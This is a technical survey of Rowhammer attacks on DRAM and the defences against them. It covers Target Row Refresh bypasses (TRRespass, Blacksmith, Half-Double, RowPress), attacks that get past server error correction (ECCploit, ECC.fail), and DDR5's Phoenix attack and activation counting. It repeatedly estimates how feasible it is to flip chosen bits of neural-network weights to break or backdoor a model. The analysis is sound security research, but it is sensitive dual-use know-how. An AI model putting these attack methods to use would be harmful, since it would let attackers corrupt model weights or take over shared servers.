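Target Row Refresh (TRR) refers to several mechanisms. An early one, Intel's pseudo-TRR, sat in the memory controller. It used an activation limit that the manufacturer had stored on the module, and refreshed the neighbours of any row that exceeded it. Frigo and colleagues found it on one server processor but found no protection in the memory controllers of the four consumer processors they tested. Most of their 42 DDR4 modules gave the limit as "unlimited", meaning the manufacturer considered them free of Rowhammer. Those systems rely entirely on the mechanism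 inside the memory chip, which manufacturers do not document.

Frigo and colleagues divide in-chip Target Row Refresh into two parts. A sampler keeps a short list of rows that seem to be activated often. An inhibitor refreshes the neighbours of those rows during the pause after a refresh command, when the memory controller must not access the chip anyway.

To find out how many rows the chip tracks, they connected modules to a programmable memory controller that let them choose when to send refresh commands. On one module, they hammered both neighbours of a row for ten rounds. They got 2,866 flips with no refresh commands between rounds, one flip with one command per round, and none with two. Ordinary refresh covers only a few rows at a time and could hardly have prevented so many flips, so the chip must have been refreshing the victim specifically. When they hammered three rows, some flips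 still occurred however many commands they sent. By hammering more rows, they worked out that this module tracked four rows and refreshed one victim per command. Hammering five rows caused flips even at the normal refresh rate. A module from another manufacturer seemed to track six rows, and hammering seven caused flips.

The weak point of Target Row Refresh is the length of its list of busy rows, not the number of refreshes. Refreshing one extra row at each of the 8,192 refresh commands per window would be enough to refresh the neighbours of 28 busy rows more than a hundred times each. But an attacker with about 1.4 million activations per window can activate 28 rows 50,000 times each, or hammer 142 rows at once if the threshold is 10,000. To be sure of catching all 142, the chip needs a list of at least that many rows for every bank. Jattke and colleagues later estimated that the lists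 in their DDR4 modules held 4 to 28 rows, using a method that tends to overestimate.

### TRRespass and Blacksmith

Frigo and colleagues first ran the standard attacks on all 42 modules and got no flips. They then wrote TRRespass, a program that tries many randomly chosen sets of rows and keeps those that cause flips, so an attacker doesn't have to work out how a chip's sampler behaves first. It caused flips on 13 of the 42 modules (31%), including some from each of the three big manufacturers, and on 5 of 13 mobile phones. Some modules required hammering as many as 19 rows.

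Google (2021) reports that a follow-up called SMASH carried out an exploit from JavaScript, the language of web pages. The attacker therefore does not necessarily need to run a native program.

TRRespass still failed on about 70% of the modules, which Jattke and colleagues attributed to its hammering every row in its set equally often. This pattern is the easiest for a sampler that estimates which rows are busiest, as long as its list is long enough to hold them all. But an attacker who needs only 10,000 to 50,000 activations has many left over. They can hammer the real aggressors in bursts when the sampler is unlikely to record them, and use the remaining activations on other rows to keep it occupied.

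Jattke and colleagues' program, Blacksmith, varies how often, when and for how long it hammers each row. They ran it for 12 hours on each of 40 DDR4 modules, bought in July 2020, in ordinary desktop machines. Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 modules and TRRespass on 15, and Blacksmith produced 87 times as many flips overall. It also flipped bits on 16 of 19 LPDDR4X devices. The other three came from one manufacturer and dated from 2020, so they may have had an improved sampler. Jattke and colleagues studied one of them and found that its protective refreshes lapsed at regular intervals. When they timed the hammering to the lapses, bits flipped on that device too.

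The sampling in graphics memory has a similar weakness but acts on a different schedule, about once every 72 refresh intervals according to Lin and colleagues.

### Half-Double and RowPress

A longer list would help against both programs, but not against the attack in *Half-Double* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2022), which should work even if the sampler catches every busy row.

TRR refreshes only the rows directly beside an aggressor, on the assumption that rows further away are safe. Suppose an attacker hammers row 1. The sampler records it as an aggressor, and the chip refreshes row 2. But a refresh is itself an activation, so each protective refresh of row 2 slightly disturbs row 3. Row 1 also weakly disturbs row 3 from two rows away. Neither effect is sufficient alone, but together they can flip bits in row 3, which gets no early refresh.

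Kogler and colleagues used this to take over fully updated Chromebooks with LPDDR4X memory that had both TRR and error correction, in under 45 minutes on average. Error correction made it harder to find weak cells in advance, because whether a flip shows up depends on the other data in the codeword. A survey of weak cells is therefore reliable only if the attacker fills the memory with the victim's data or with data that behaves the same way. Kogler and colleagues did not know the victim's data, so they hammered without a survey and checked for success afterwards. An attacker targeting a model that anyone can download knows the weights and could use them to run the survey.

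Basic PARA probably has the same weakness. Its formula covers only the row next to the aggressor, and each refresh of that row also activates it, which can disturb the next row out. Refreshing the whole memory faster protects rows at any distance from the aggressor, which is its one advantage over the targeted schemes.

Kim and colleagues had concluded from a control experiment with a row that stayed open that activations were the right thing to count. *RowPress* (2023) gives evidence against this. It reports that, in 164 DDR4 chips from all three big manufacturers, keeping the aggressor row open longer on each activation also disturbed nearby rows and reduced the number of activations needed for a flip. An ordinary program can cause this by reading many different parts of one row, because the controller keeps the row open to serve the reads. On a system with TRR in its memory chips, such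 a program flipped bits where conventional hammering could not.

RowPress affects different cells from Rowhammer, and it gets worse as manufacturers shrink the cells. A later summary, *RowPress Vulnerability in Modern DRAM Chips* (2024), reports measurements taken at 80°C, so the numbers may differ in a cooler machine. Because of RowPress, a hammer threshold measured with quick activations is too optimistic. PARA's $N$ must be below that threshold, or the scheme must account for how long each row stays open. The same applies to the activation counters in DDR5.

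### What sampling still stops

TRR is still worth having. DeepHammer hammers the rows on either side of each victim row, which is one of the standard patterns that flipped no bits on 42 DDR4 modules. An attacker who reused the DDR3 attack unchanged would probably have failed on all of them.

Protection against Blacksmith varies widely between modules. Blacksmith flipped bits in all 40 modules, but a quarter of them had about 500 flips or fewer in 256 MB of memory, while the worst had 138,601. This variation matters a great deal to an attacker who needs to flip one particular bit of a network. The last column below estimates the chance that 256 MB contains at least one page where a bit at a chosen position can flip from 0 to 1. The estimate applies the formula of Tol and colleagues to the flips that Blacksmith found, and assumes that they fall evenly over the positions in a page.

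| Module (letter gives the manufacturer) | Flips in 256 MB with TRRespass | Flips in 256 MB with Blacksmith | Chance of reaching a chosen bit with Blacksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 (most flips) | 3,871 | 138,601 | 88% |
| A10 | 505 | 3,051 | 5% |
| C2 | none | 2,551 | 4% |
| B5 (fewest flips) | none | 14 | 0.02% |

With TRRespass, the chance on the worst module would be 8% instead of 88%. The even spread is a simplification, because on 65% of the modules the flips were concentrated in some of the chips, and therefore at certain byte positions. Some weights are then easier to reach than the table indicates, and others cannot be reached. On module A1, the best pattern flipped bits in only one of every eight byte positions.

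Conventional exploits are also possible on fewer modules when they need more specific bit flips. Jattke and colleagues found flips that could corrupt a 2,048-bit cryptographic key on 30 of the 40 modules, but only 15 had flips usable for an attack that needs one of 29 specific bits in a 4 KB page of program code.

An attack on weights can be much less exact than that. CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs on a simulated module with about 86 weak cells per gigabyte. Module B5, the most resistant of the 40, gave 14 flips in 256 MB, or 56 per gigabyte if the rest of the module is similar. The comparison is rough because it sets a simulation against a single sweep, but it suggests that having few bits that flip gives a module little protection.

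Because of sampling, the attacker also has to spend time finding a pattern that works on the victim's type of memory, though the search can be short. When a fourth manufacturer asked Jattke and colleagues to test its chips, which they had never studied, Blacksmith produced the first flips after 13 minutes on one device, 28 minutes on another and 3 hours 43 minutes on a third. The program is public, so operators can run the same search on their own modules, and the researchers report that major companies have started to do so. Finding flips shows that a module is vulnerable, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is safe, since the LPDDR4X device with the regular lapses had also passed.

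## Error-correcting memory in servers: ECCploit and ECC.fail

DeepHammer and Blacksmith ran on desktop computers, whose memory usually has no check bits. Error-correcting memory, which most high-end servers have, does not always stop Rowhammer, although many people expected it to. VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed this on DDR3 servers in *ECCploit* (2018), and in 2025 a different team got wrong data past the error correction of DDR4 servers. Both attacks were much slower than attacks on unprotected memory, and both left traces that an operator could have noticed.

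### Check bits on extra chips

An ordinary memory module sends the processor 64 bits at a time, and each of its chips supplies a few of them. A server module has extra chips of the same type, for example nine instead of eight, and sends 72 bits. The additional eight are check bits. The chips only store them, while the memory controller computes them on every write and checks them on every read. Rowhammer can flip check bits as easily as data bits because both are stored in the same kind of cell and in the same rows.

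The DDR3 and DDR4 standards fix the ratio at one check bit for every eight data bits. The processor maker chooses the code and how much data each codeword covers. Chipkill, a stronger family of codes than SECDED, can correct all the errors from one chip, even if the whole chip has failed. It treats a group of neighbouring bits, usually four or eight from one chip, as a single symbol and corrects the symbol as a unit. The AMD server processor that Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues examined in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019) computes 16 check bits over 128 data bits. It can correct any errors within one eight-bit symbol and detect errors in two symbols.

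Chipkill protects well against a failing chip but adds less against Rowhammer. Every chip holds a slice of each row, so the flips in a hammered row can fall in any chip. If a codeword takes an equal share from each of 18 chips, two randomly placed flips fall in the same chip only about one time in 18. Otherwise Chipkill, like SECDED, can at best report an error that it cannot repair.

### What the machine does with an error

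After a correctable error, the controller sends the corrected data to the processor, writes the corrected codeword back to memory, and reports the error. Depending on the settings, either the operating system receives an exception and logs it, or the firmware handles the error first and identifies the module and address that failed. Handling thousands of exceptions would slow the machine down, so the operating system may switch to reading the error counters periodically.

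Detecting an uncorrectable error should stop the damage from spreading, because the operating system can then restart the machine, end the program that read the bad data or take the affected page out of use.

Some controllers also scrub the memory, reading through all of it in the background and repairing single flips before a second random error is likely to land in the same codeword. Cojocar and colleagues reported that a full pass takes a few hours, and therefore ignored scrubbing in their analysis. Rowhammer can flip several bits of a codeword within one 64-millisecond refresh window. A later scrub also can't detect flips that turn one valid codeword into another.

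Servers do not always respond safely to memory errors that they detect but cannot correct. Under the default settings of Debian 9 Linux, an AMD Opteron server crashed on such an error, which is the safe outcome, but an Intel Xeon E3 server kept running and passed the corrupted data to the program. The Linux driver had failed to set up the Xeon's error reporting, so the operating system logged nothing, and the firmware logged errors only once they passed a threshold. On that machine, two flips in different symbols were enough to corrupt data, even though the code had detected them.

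### ECCploit: assembling an error that passes the checks

An attacker has to know a working code to get past it, and processor makers do not publish their codes. But the codes are linear, which means the check bits for any word are the exclusive-or of the check bits for each of its 1s taken alone. A code with 64 data bits can therefore be fully described with 64 measurements. Linearity also means that flipping a given bit makes the same checks fail whatever the data are, so Cojocar and colleagues could work out a code by flipping one bit at a time and noting which checks failed.

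To recover the processors' error-correcting codes, the ECCploit team flipped bits by short-circuiting lines on the memory socket with syringe needles, with a test feature built into some processors, and with Rowhammer itself. Two Intel machines reported too little about the errors for this to work, so the team chilled their memory to preserve its contents and read the check bits on another machine whose code it already knew. The work took a year. Keeping a code secret is still not a lasting defence, because an attacker needs to do this work only once for each processor model, and the team published the codes it recovered.

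Once it had the codes, the team searched by computer for errors that pass every check. In the AMD code, three flips are enough if one of them hits a check bit, and four if all are in the data. In the Intel code, four are enough. These counts include only flips that produce another valid codeword. They probably understate the risk, because some triple flips would make the Intel decoder "repair" a correct bit, as in the small code worked through earlier.

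The next obstacle is the search. A single flip is invisible because the controller repairs it, and two in the same codeword can crash the machine. Cojocar and colleagues found ways round both problems:

- Corrections take time. On one of the machines a read that needed a correction was 563 times slower than a normal one, and on the other it was only about 1% slower, but repeated measurements still revealed it.
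- On these modules a cell flipped only if the rows beside it held the opposite value in the same position. By choosing the data in their own rows, attackers can therefore expose one cell of a codeword at a time.

The survey then causes only errors the controller can repair. Weak cells in a codeword turned out not to influence each other, so the attacker can identify them one at a time, look up which combinations pass the checks, and expose only those cells together in the final attack.

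Few modules had enough weak cells to defeat both the AMD and Intel codes. The team bought error-correcting modules with chips from four manufacturers, and only one manufacturer's module produced silent errors on both the AMD and Intel machines. On that module, about 65 of the roughly 109,000 rows tested (0.06%) had the four flips needed to defeat the Intel code. The team also applied the codes to a published database of flips from 14 desktop DDR3 modules. Ten modules had flips that could pass the AMD code, but only five had flips that could pass the Intel code when the machine handled errors properly.

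The team found 265 usable combinations on the Intel machine. The table gives the search time for all of them and for each of three known attacks.

| Goal | Without ECC | ECC, bad data visible | ECC, timing each word | ECC, timing whole rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 265 combinations | at most 1 minute | 4 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks |
| First one that can change a page table | under 2 seconds | 19 minutes | 12 hours | 4 days |
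| Altering an RSA public key | under 1 minute | 2 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Bypassing the password check in `sudo` | 6 minutes | 32 minutes | 12 hours | 4 days |

The column for visible bad data applies to the misconfigured server, which never crashed. The two timing columns are more relevant to a server that handles errors correctly.

After the search, error correction offers little further protection, and the attack takes seconds or minutes. In the page-table attack, 39.9% of attempts gave the attacker access to a page that belonged to someone else. In 2.5% of attempts, that page was a page table, which would let the attacker read and write any memory on the machine. The other attempts changed nothing and did not crash the server.

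Cojocar and colleagues expected error correction combined with Target Row Refresh to make such attacks much harder. DDR4 servers have both.

### ECC.fail: two flips and a wrong repair

In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 DDR4 server modules that Hynix made between 2017 and 2022. With error correction switched off, they flipped bits on all 30 using a programmable memory controller and on 24 of them in an Intel server. Among earlier search programs, TRRespass produced no flips and Blacksmith produced at most about 32 per row. Hynix's sampler tracks only one aggressor row in each bank, and a method designed to exploit this weakness caused about 85 to 140 flips per row on most of the 24 modules.

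The team then recorded the traffic between memory and processor with about $3,000 of second-hand equipment and worked out the error-correcting code used by Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake server processors. Each 576-bit codeword holds 64 bytes of data and 64 check bits. If the code is used only for detection, it detects any three flips, but 1,186 patterns of four flips change one valid codeword into another. Four weak cells very rarely line up with one of these patterns, and the modules averaged less than one such location per gigabyte.

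But Intel also uses the code to repair failed chips, which lets an attacker corrupt data with fewer flips. Suppose one of the undetectable four-bit patterns has two bits in chip A, one in chip B and one in chip C, and Rowhammer flips only the bits in B and C. The checks fail, and the decoder looks for a single faulty chip that could explain the result. Inverting the two bits in chip A makes every check pass, so the decoder inverts them. All four bits are now wrong, and the program receives the data as successfully repaired.

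Of the 1,186 patterns, 275 spread over three chips in this way. There are about 157,000 ways to flip two bits in different chips, so roughly one pair in 570 leads to a wrong repair. Kamadan and colleagues observed that flips across chips otherwise crash the machine. Still, on 19 of the 24 modules they found thousands of places per gigabyte where two flips would be enough, up to about 8,500 on average for the worst type. The ability to repair a whole chip therefore halved the number of flips the attacker needed.

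Correction delays again revealed weak cells without a crash. The slow software response that Cojocar and colleagues had measured was gone, but the controller rereads a faulty codeword three times before it treats the error as a memory fault rather than a fault on the connecting wires. A corrected read takes three to four times as long as a normal one. The processor scrambles data before storing them, but it uses the same masks after every restart and on every machine. The mask had changed at each restart on the DDR3 desktop in the DeepHammer study.

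In ten runs on an otherwise idle server, the attack took 2.5 hours on average to produce the first wrong data that a program could see, and the server never crashed. When a benchmark program ran at the same time, the average rose to 10.4 hours and five of the ten runs ended in a crash. The team used the method to alter a 1,024-bit RSA public key, after which the server accepted signatures that the key's owner had not made. Intel and the motherboard maker ASRock judged the findings out of scope.

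| | ECCploit | ECC.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR3 without Target Row Refresh | DDR4 with Target Row Refresh, one manufacturer |
| Processors attacked | Intel Xeon E3; codes of four AMD and Intel models examined | Intel Cascade Lake |
| Flips needed in a codeword | 3 or 4 (2 on the misconfigured server) | 2 in particular places |
| Time | 12 hours to 4 days for a usable page-table flip | 2.5 hours idle or 10.4 hours under load for any visible flip |
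| What the attack changed | page tables, RSA keys, the `sudo` program | RSA keys |

ECC.fail measured the time to the first wrong bit anywhere, while the ECCploit times are for flips that suit a particular target, so the times in the table do not show that DDR4 servers are weaker.

### How far ECC stops Rowhammer

ECC repairs most isolated flips, and a careless attack usually crashes the machine. On the most vulnerable type of module that Kamadan and colleagues tested in volume, hammering caused about 130 flips in a row of 128 codewords. If those flips were scattered at random, about 35 codewords would have two or more, and nearly all of those would crash the machine. An attacker who wants to corrupt data without crashing the machine has to expose a few cells at a time, which is why the search takes hours or weeks.

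A crash is still a successful attack for someone who only wants to take a server down. Cojocar and colleagues report that researchers had expected ECC to limit Rowhammer to causing crashes. This is roughly true for modules with few weak cells but not for modules with many, and the label doesn't show which kind a server has. Nine of the 14 modules in the DDR3 database could not have produced a silent four-flip error under the Intel code, while on the worst module 6% of rows could have.

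There is little evidence either that current servers are vulnerable or that they are safe. The DDR4 result covers two generations of Intel processors and one memory manufacturer. Kamadan and colleagues did not test Samsung or Micron server modules, and they expect AMD's codes to differ. Six of the 30 modules produced no flips in the server, but all six did under the programmable controller, so the server result does not show that they are safe.

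Operators can also use up the margin that ECC provides. Cojocar and colleagues warned that manufacturers had begun to refresh memory less often to save power, relying on ECC to repair the extra errors. Less frequent refresh makes a server easier to attack.

### Watching for corrected errors

One argument for ECC is that it can expose an attacker's search for usable flips. The attacker has to survey the victim's own memory module, and every flip found along the way is a corrected error that the machine can log. During the ECC.fail attack, both the operating system and the motherboard's management controller logged such errors. The search also causes many of them. Before testing a row, Kamadan and colleagues excluded codewords whose check bits flipped too readily, about 24 in each row, and each of these had caused at least one corrected error. This step took about 20 minutes.

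*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that treats three or more flips in one row as a sign of Rowhammer. If the logging was fast and complete, this rule would have raised an alarm on the first row, more than two hours before the average attack succeeded. *Thunderhammer* (2025) mentions Copy-on-Flip, a software system that responds to such warnings by moving a victim's data to new memory pages.

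This defence depends on somebody recording the errors and acting on them. The misconfigured Intel server logged no errors in the operating system and logged only repeated errors in the firmware. Kamadan and colleagues recommend that operators log more detail and lower the number of flips that triggers a report. But on the AMD server, Debian let every user read the error log, so an attacker could look up the corrections instead of timing them.

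Even a complete log needs interpretation, because overheating and faults in the processor's cache also cause error reports. Herrmann and colleagues describe distinguishing harmless flips from malicious ones as an open problem. A log entry also cannot prove that the data are sound. In ECC.fail, the decoder reports a successful repair as it corrupts the data, so the final attack looks the same in the log as the harmless corrections before it.

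An attacker who takes over the operating system can delete the error log. To address this, Herrmann and colleagues built HammerWatch, which adds each error report to a running hash inside a tamper-resistant security chip. A separate machine requires the signed hash before exchanging data with the server. The attacker can suppress later reports but cannot remove those already recorded during the search for usable bit flips. HammerWatch detects a compromise after it happens but does not prevent it, and the team tested it on 20,000 simulated access patterns, not on live attacks.

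When weights are kept in a rented virtual machine, the provider can usually see these reports but the customer cannot, so the customer may have to rely on the provider to notice errors. VUSec advised cloud providers to check that error reporting works, make sure their systems respond safely to errors, and eventually retire vulnerable memory.

### Weights served from CPU memory

Neither team attacked a neural network, so how well ECC protects weights has to be inferred from the reported numbers. ECC defeats attacks that flip isolated bits, as it does with DeepHammer. One such attack is OneFlip, which changes a network's behaviour by flipping a single weight bit and which The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) mentions alongside ECC.fail. During inference, the processor reads the flipped bit, and so corrects it, when it produces the next token, whereas a scrub might take hours to reach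 it.

Attacks that need flips at specific bit positions are barely practical. DeepHammer surveyed a whole memory bank for weak cells in five hours. The ECC.fail search took about 35 minutes for each 8 KB row, so surveying one gigabyte row by row would take nearly nine years. An attacker could not expect to find the 13 matching flips that broke VGG-16, let alone the 1,475 that the ResNet-50 backdoor needed.

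CoarseHammer is a more serious concern because it accepts any flip in a small group of sensitive numbers and often worked in simulation with only about 86 weak cells per gigabyte. Collecting 86 usable flips at one every 2.5 hours would take nine days on an idle server. This rough estimate favours the attacker, because each flip works only if the victim's data have the right values at that spot. On a server busy answering requests, each flip would take about four times as long, and judging by ECC.fail, about half the searches would end in a crash.

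A wrong repair also does more damage than a plain flip. It changes four bits in the same 64 bytes, which hold 32 weights in FP16. If the bits fall at random, the chance that at least one is the top exponent bit of a weight is about one in five. Two of the changes are flips in the memory cells, and each can go in only one direction. The decoder inverts the other two bits whatever their value, so it can turn a 0 into a 1 even where the memory cells could not.

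Taking over the machine may be an easier way to corrupt the weights than flipping their bits. An attacker who gains control of the page tables, as ECCploit did in 2.5% of attempts, can overwrite the weights directly without finding weak memory cells beneath them, and the memory controller will compute correct check bits for the new values. A checksum computed when the weights were loaded would reveal both this change and a wrong repair, as long as the attacker cannot also tamper with the program that checks it.

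## DDR5 memory: on-die error correction, the Phoenix attack and activation counting

The DDR4 servers in the ECC.fail study store check bits on extra chips, and the processor corrects errors. In the next generation, DDR5, every memory chip also stores its own check bits and corrects errors before sending data, so even a DDR5 laptop without ECC memory has some error correction. DDR5's refresh window is half as long as DDR4's. At the timings given for a current chip in *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026), an attacker can make at most about 620,000 activations in one bank per refresh window, less than half the DDR4 figure.

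### Error correction inside the chip

Manufacturers added on-die ECC to improve yield, the share of chips good enough to sell. As cells shrink, more of them fail at random, usually one at a time. A DDR5 chip computes 8 check bits for every 128 data bits and stores all 136 bits together as a codeword. It can correct one bad bit per codeword, so a chip with isolated bad cells is still usable. The chip does not send the check bits to the memory controller or report its corrections.

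This code corrects one flipped bit but, unlike SECDED, cannot reliably detect two, because that would take a ninth check bit for 128 data bits. Its eight checks can fail in 255 combinations, 136 of which each point to one bit in the codeword. Two flips always produce a combination that points to neither flipped bit. If these combinations are spread evenly over the other 253, a little over half of all double flips (134 in 253) point to a third, correct bit, which the decoder then inverts. The chip sends out three wrong bits in those cases and two in the others, or one fewer for each flip that hit a check bit. The processor gets no warning that the data are wrong.

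On-die error correction fixes the data returned by a read but leaves the flipped bit in the memory cells. Jattke (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* that flips can therefore accumulate. Refreshing a cell preserves the flipped value, so a second flip in the same codeword may come much later. The DDR5 standard includes a background scrub that writes corrected data back, but a full pass can take a day. Writing new data also clears the error, but an operator may not rewrite the weights for hours or days.

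On-die correction also makes corrected errors a weaker warning than they are on a DDR4 server. A DDR5 chip corrects single flips itself, so the memory controller first detects an error when a codeword already has two. A checksum over the weights also misses single flips, because the processor computes it from corrected data. The weights still read correctly while a codeword has only one flip, but the checksum doesn't reveal that the chip could not correct another flip in that codeword. An operator could remove the single flips by reading the weights and writing them back.

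### Extra refresh time that processors do not use

The DDR5 standard also includes refresh management, which is meant to give the chip more time for protective refreshes. The memory controller counts the activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit set by the chip's manufacturer, the controller sends a refresh management (RFM) command and pauses briefly so that the chip can refresh the neighbours of rows its sampler has recorded. Ordinary refresh commands lower the count, so only unusually heavy activity triggers RFM commands.

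Refresh management is optional, and Jattke found that none of three Intel and AMD processors used it, even under a Rowhammer attack. The Intel processors had a separate defence in the memory controller. An RFM command only gives the chip extra time, so if the sampler has missed the real aggressors, the chip still refreshes the wrong rows.

### Phoenix: staying in step with the sampler

DDR5 resisted software attacks for several years. Jattke (2024) presented the ZenHammer attack on AMD computers and reported bit flips on only one of ten DDR5 modules, though that module had 41,995 flips in 256 MB. Blacksmith had caused flips in every DDR4 module in its test.

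DDR5's resistance to earlier Rowhammer attacks probably came from the chip's internal sampling of frequently activated rows, not from sturdier cells. *REFault* tested two DDR5 modules, from Samsung and Micron, by blocking refresh commands and hammering both neighbours of each test row. Bits in the weakest rows flipped after about 16,000 activations of each neighbour, which is similar to DDR4.

In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this sampling works in chips from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer. The attack programs that had worked on DDR4 relied on the sampler's behaviour repeating every 16 refresh intervals. On one DDR5 module it repeated every 128 intervals and on another every 2,608, or about 10 milliseconds. Both samplers still rarely sampled certain intervals in each cycle. An attacker has to hammer the real aggressor rows only in those intervals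 and fill the others with accesses to decoy rows.

On modules with the 128-interval cycle, the attack could use only 32 intervals, or a quarter, of each cycle. At 50 activations per interval, the aggressors get 50 × 8,192 / 4 = 102,400 activations in a standard refresh window. The modules of this type on which the team based its estimate needed slightly more, 103,300 on average. However, the two modules that the team studied closely refreshed each row 1.3 and 2.0 times less often than the standard 8,192 commands per window would imply, which gave the attack more time.

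The attack also has to stay in step with the refresh commands for that whole time. A program cannot see these commands and has to infer them from short pauses in memory access. Missing a single one shifts the hammering into the wrong intervals. With the ZenHammer method, the chance of staying in step long enough was about one in 590,000. Phoenix corrects for missed refreshes by checking how much time has passed since the last one it detected and skipping ahead in the pattern if the gap is too long. In recorded traces, it identified all 67 missed refreshes.

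On ten SK Hynix server modules connected to a programmable memory controller, between 4% and 23% of the tested rows had visible flips after one refresh window of hammering, and between 93% and 100% had them after five. According to Jattke, the share rises because hammering over several windows is more likely to begin just after a row's refresh, when the attacker has the most time before the next one, and because a second flip can occur alongside a single flip that on-die ECC had hidden, which makes the error visible.

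The team then ran Phoenix on a desktop computer with an AMD Zen 4 processor and default settings, using 15 SK Hynix modules made between late 2021 and late 2024. Bits flipped in all 15 modules. The team used the positions of these flips to simulate three known attacks.

| Target of the attack | Modules with a usable flip | Average time to the first usable flip |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables | 15 of 15 | 2 min 36 s |
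| RSA-2048 key of another virtual machine | 11 of 15 | 6 min 20 s |
| `sudo` program | 5 of 15 | over 36 min |

The Phoenix researchers also carried out the full page-table attack, and their fastest run gained complete control of the machine in 109 seconds. As in the Half-Double attack, error correction made the results of the search for weak cells depend on the stored data, so the researchers filled the test rows with data resembling what the victim would later store there.

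Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix and slowed the machine by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. The measurements above help explain why tripling was enough. On the more closely studied module with the short cycle, 50 activations per interval over the longer real refresh period come to about 138,000. Tripling the rate cuts that to 46,000, below the 56,600 that the module's weakest tested row needed. Doubling it would have left 69,000, enough for that row. This margin applies to this pattern and these modules, so tripling the rate may not stop a better pattern or protect a more fragile chip.

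AMD responded with a BIOS update. The study tested modules from only one manufacturer, and neither the desktop nor the programmable controller had system-level ECC, so the results do not show how well DDR5 servers withstand the attack. Google, which took part in the work, says in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that it is still investigating other hardware.

### How far DDR5 protects weights

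On-die ECC probably hides most of the flips that Phoenix causes. The attack's shorter pattern produced roughly 13,000 visible flips in 256 MB on average, and the longer one about 5,000. If weak cells are scattered at random and each visible failure needs two in one codeword, 13,000 visible flips correspond to some 400,000 flips in the cells, of which the chip would be repairing about 97%. This estimate is rough, but it puts the density of weak cells at about 0.02%, not far below the 0.05% that Roy and colleagues cite for other recent memory.

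The remaining 3% can be enough for an attack on a neural network. The formula of Tol and colleagues gives 256 MB with 5,000 to 13,000 flips a 7% to 18% chance of containing a page that can flip one chosen bit of the weights in the right direction, assuming that half the flips go each way. That chance is higher than for most of the DDR4 modules shown earlier. Even 5,000 flips in 256 MB come to about 20,000 per gigabyte, more than 200 times the density at which CoarseHammer often worked in simulation.

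The attacker loses some precision because a visible flip usually comes with at least one other flip in the same codeword. On a typical desktop module, the 16 data bytes of a codeword belong to a single 64-byte block, so the other flip often lands in a nearby weight. This matters for a backdoor that must leave normal accuracy intact, but hardly at all for an attack that only aims to ruin the network.

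Many server processors can encrypt memory, but Google judges that this offers no valuable defence unless the hardware also verifies the data's integrity. Encryption could even help an attacker if the weights are stored in FP16. Common designs encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so one visible flip makes eight weights decrypt to random numbers. Each has a 50% chance of a 1 in its top exponent bit, so the chance that at least one does is 99.6%. The attacker can then produce a very large weight without hitting a particular bit, although making a precise change becomes almost impossible.

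None of these studies attacked a neural network in DDR5 memory, so the numbers describe an untested opportunity. An attacker who had already taken over the machine through its page tables would not need to flip bits in the network's weights.

### Counting every activation

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) replaces the sampler's short list with a counter for every row. JEDEC, the industry body that writes the memory standards, added it to DDR5 as an optional feature, and Google helped to define it. The sequence runs as follows:

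1. Each row has extra cells that hold its counter. When the controller closes the row, the chip reads the counter, adds one and writes it back.
2. If the counter has reached a limit called the back-off threshold, the chip raises an alert on a signal line to the controller.
3. The controller may carry on for up to 180 nanoseconds, enough for three more activations. Then it has to stop and send one, two or four RFM commands, depending on the configuration.
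4. Each command pauses the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. *MOAT* (2024), which proposes a detailed design for the chip's side, equates this to the time for refreshing five rows. During the pause the chip refreshes the rows around the aggressor and resets the aggressor's counter.
5. The chip cannot raise another alert until the controller has made one, two or four further activations, the same number as the RFM commands it sent.

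According to *PVAC* (2026), refreshes also count as activations. This should close the gap that Half-Double exploited, where protective refreshes of one row disturbed the next. *PVAC* proposes going further by counting the disturbance each victim row receives, so that the chip refreshes the row at risk rather than every row around a frequently activated one.

The counters do not measure how long a row stays open, which is what RowPress exploits. Taneja and Qureshi leave RowPress to the memory controller, which can limit it by closing rows promptly.

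### A budget for one threshold

The back-off threshold, the activation count at which the chip raises an alert, has to be below the hammer threshold by at least the number of activations an attacker can make while the alert is pending. Taneja and Qureshi report measured DDR5 hammer thresholds of 5,000 to 12,000 activations for each of the two rows beside a victim, and they design for 3,000 to be safe. With that design threshold, a chip that raised its alert at 2,900 would leave a margin of 100 activations per row.

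An attacker who hammers one row, or one pair, gains only a few activations beyond the limit. Using many rows at once is more dangerous. With 620,000 activations, an attacker can bring about 214 rows to just below 2,900 and then push them all over the limit in quick succession. In the slowest configuration, each alert brings one RFM command, which gives the chip time to deal with one aggressor in the bank. Meanwhile the attacker makes four activations, one before the next alert and three during the 180 nanoseconds after it. If $r$ rows are still waiting and the attacker spreads these four evenly, each row gains $4/r$. The last row therefore reaches

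$$2{,}900 + \sum_{r=1}^{214}\frac{4}{r} \;\approx\; 2{,}900 + 4\,(\ln 214 + 0.58) \;\approx\; 2{,}924 .$$

That leaves a margin of 76 activations. The excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows, so the scheme also works for memory with a much lower hammer threshold. If the threshold is 100, an alert at 60 activations is just low enough. The attacker could then prepare about 10,300 rows, the excess would be 39, and the last row would stop at 99 activations.

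Below that, the chip needs more commands per alert. With four commands, the attacker gets seven activations for every four rows the chip handles, and the excess is about 18 even if the attack uses all 65,536 rows of a bank. This agrees well with *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024), the first rigorous analysis of PRAC, which found it secure down to a hammer threshold of 20.

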